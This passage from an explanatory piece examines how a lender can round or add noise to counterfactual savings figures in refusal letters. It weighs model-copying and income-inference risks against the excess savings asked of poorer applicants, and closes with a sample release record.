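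The best argument for noise is that it can carry a formal guarantee, but only if the lender knows the sensitivity, which is the most that one past borrower's record could move the savings threshold. ε is the sensitivity divided by the noise scale, so a sensitivity of £500 and a noise scale of £1,000 would give an ε of 0.5. But our applicant's threshold is 16 divided by the model's weight on savings, which grows without limit as that weight approaches zero. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding noise to a probability, which can't change by more than 1. The lender could instead limit its figures to between zero and £20,000. The sensitivity would then be £20,000, and an ε of 1 would require noise with a scale of £20,000 and a margin of £46,000.

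Guessing a smaller sensitivity is risky. The same method in *Where Privacy Belongs* assumed that one link in a network could change any number in the explanation by at most 1, but the researchers measured a change of 10.3. The average attack had an AUC of only 0.54 because more than 90% of the pairs of networks tested gave identical explanations, but the worst case had an AUC of 1.

### Choosing between an exact and a rounded figure

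The choice is now mainly between the exact savings figure and the rounded one. The rival lender in the threat statement can submit 500 applications, so it can recover this rule whichever design the lender uses. The design matters more against the letting agent, who can submit only two invented applications before reading a tenant's letter. The agent could learn the rule from two letters with exact figures and then work out the tenant's income, but rounded figures would reveal only two ranges. Even if the agent already knew the rule, a letter with a rounded figure of £5,000 would show only that the tenant earns between about £17,000 and £83,000.

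Rounding to £5,000 is coarser than the lender needs. If the lender rounded up to the next £1,000, the agent still couldn't work out the exact rule from two letters, and an attacker would need 22 applications to recover it. Applicants would oversave by less than £1,000, and our applicant's figure would stay at £4,000. An agent who did know the rule could narrow her income to a range about £13,000 wide, which gives her less privacy than the £5,000 letter but much more than the exact figure. Rounding to £1,000 therefore looks like the best choice for this lender.

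### Where one change serves both aims

Hiding the exact threshold usually leaves applicants somewhat worse off, but other changes, such as asking for savings alone or keeping stored records out of the letter, both help applicants and improve privacy.

Rounding up can also protect an applicant against retraining, but only if it happens to leave enough margin. Our applicant's £5,000 letter would still be valid if both weights fell by 0.5, but someone whose threshold was £4,975 would get the same letter with only £25 to spare. A promise to honour the figure would protect both applicants without revealing anything more about the model.

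Coarser advice may even be easier to understand. In a study of 127 people, *Features of Explainability* found that participants understood explanations about categories more easily than explanations about continuous quantities. A savings band is a kind of category, but the study didn't test rounded figures, so the lender would have to check this in its own trial.

### Who pays for the protection

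An average can look acceptable even when one group is told to save far more than necessary. Suppose the lender rounds savings targets up to the next multiple of £5,000 and has 1,000 refused applicants. The incomes of 900 are spread evenly between £17,000 and £30,000, and those of the other 100 between £10,000 and £16,600. On average, the lender asks applicants to save about £940 more than necessary. The excess averages about £510 for the 900 but about £4,750 for the 100 poorest applicants, whose thresholds are just above £5,000 and are therefore rounded up to £10,000. Someone earning £16,000 would be told to save almost £5,000 too much, compared with £25 for someone earning £17,000.

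Rounding to £1,000 nearly removes this gap. The averages become about £510 and £750.

The same thing can happen with false advice. A false-letter rate of 5% could mean that everyone runs the same risk, or that half the letters are false for a group that makes up a tenth of applicants. A margin also adds the largest percentage to the savings targets of people who were nearly approved. Someone who needed another £500 would be told to save £2,800 on average, more than five times as much, while the same margin adds 29% for someone who needed £8,000.

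These burdens add to existing differences between groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes research on credit and reoffending models in which some demographic groups had to change more features, and by larger amounts, to get the same outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) likewise found large gaps between groups in how much people had to change under ordinary models. It also showed that a developer could train a model to hide such a gap. In an audit, the manipulated models required changes of similar size from both groups, but they required much smaller changes from the advantaged group once its members had made a particular small adjustment to their applications.

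*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (2023) describes a common measure of these gaps, the difference between groups' average costs. The lender should also look at the highest costs within each group, which the group's average can hide. It should compare the letters with the exact figures too, to tell how much of a gap comes from the model and how much from the protection.

Leakage can also be unequal across groups. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) cites evidence that membership attacks succeed more often against some groups than others, even when the model is trained privately. It proposes that the ratio of benefit to privacy cost should be the same for every group. This accounts for exposure, which fairness tests usually ignore, but the ratio is another single score. A group with half the benefit and half the exposure of other groups would have the same ratio, yet its members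 might prefer more loans even with more exposure. The lender should therefore report benefit and exposure separately.

Ezzeddine (2026), in *Analyzing the Interplay Between Privacy, Explainability, and Fairness in Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, warns that strong privacy guarantees can hinder fairness audits. If the lender required an extra £300 in savings from people in certain postcodes, letters that round amounts to multiples of £5,000 would seldom reveal the difference. An outside auditor would need confidential access to the exact figures.

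### The release record

The lender should write down its decision in a form that someone else can check. If it chose to round up to the next £1,000, the record might look like this:

| Entry | What the lender might write |
|---|---|
| Design | One savings figure, rounded up to the next £1,000. The letter also names the features used. The generator reads the classifier but no customer records. |
| Threats considered | A neighbour testing membership, a rival copying the model, a letting agent inferring income, and someone who collects many applicants' letters. |
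| Usefulness tested | Every figure was enough under the current model. The excess was always below £1,000. Results are listed by income band and demographic group. |
| Leakage tested | Recovering the rule takes 22 applications with letters and 28 without. Membership results are listed for each attack and group, with and without letters. |
| Designs rejected | The exact figure reveals the rule in two letters. Rounding to £5,000 costs the poorest applicants too much. Noise gives false advice. |
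| Still open | No trial has shown how people understand the rounded figure. The rival can still copy the model from decisions. The letters carry no formal privacy guarantee. |
| Owner and review date | The person who can stop the release, and the date of the next full test. |

The entry for collected letters is there because a limit on applications per person wouldn't stop an attack that uses them. Babaei and colleagues designed their attack on collected counterfactuals partly to get around such limits.

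The record should also list the events that trigger a new test, including retraining the model, adopting a new generator, adding a feature, or the publication of a stronger attack. A complaint from someone who followed a letter and was still refused should also trigger one, because it may reveal a fault that the tests missed. So should a new tool that lets applicants try out invented figures, since an attacker could combine its answers with the letters.

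Even a change in the rounding can reveal more than the lender intends. Suppose the lender first rounds up to multiples of £5,000 and later switches to multiples of £3,000. Our applicant's first letter gives £5,000, so her threshold is between zero and £5,000. Her second gives £6,000, which puts it between £3,000 and £6,000. Together, the letters narrow it to between £3,000 and £5,000. The new test therefore has to include the letters that the lender has already sent.
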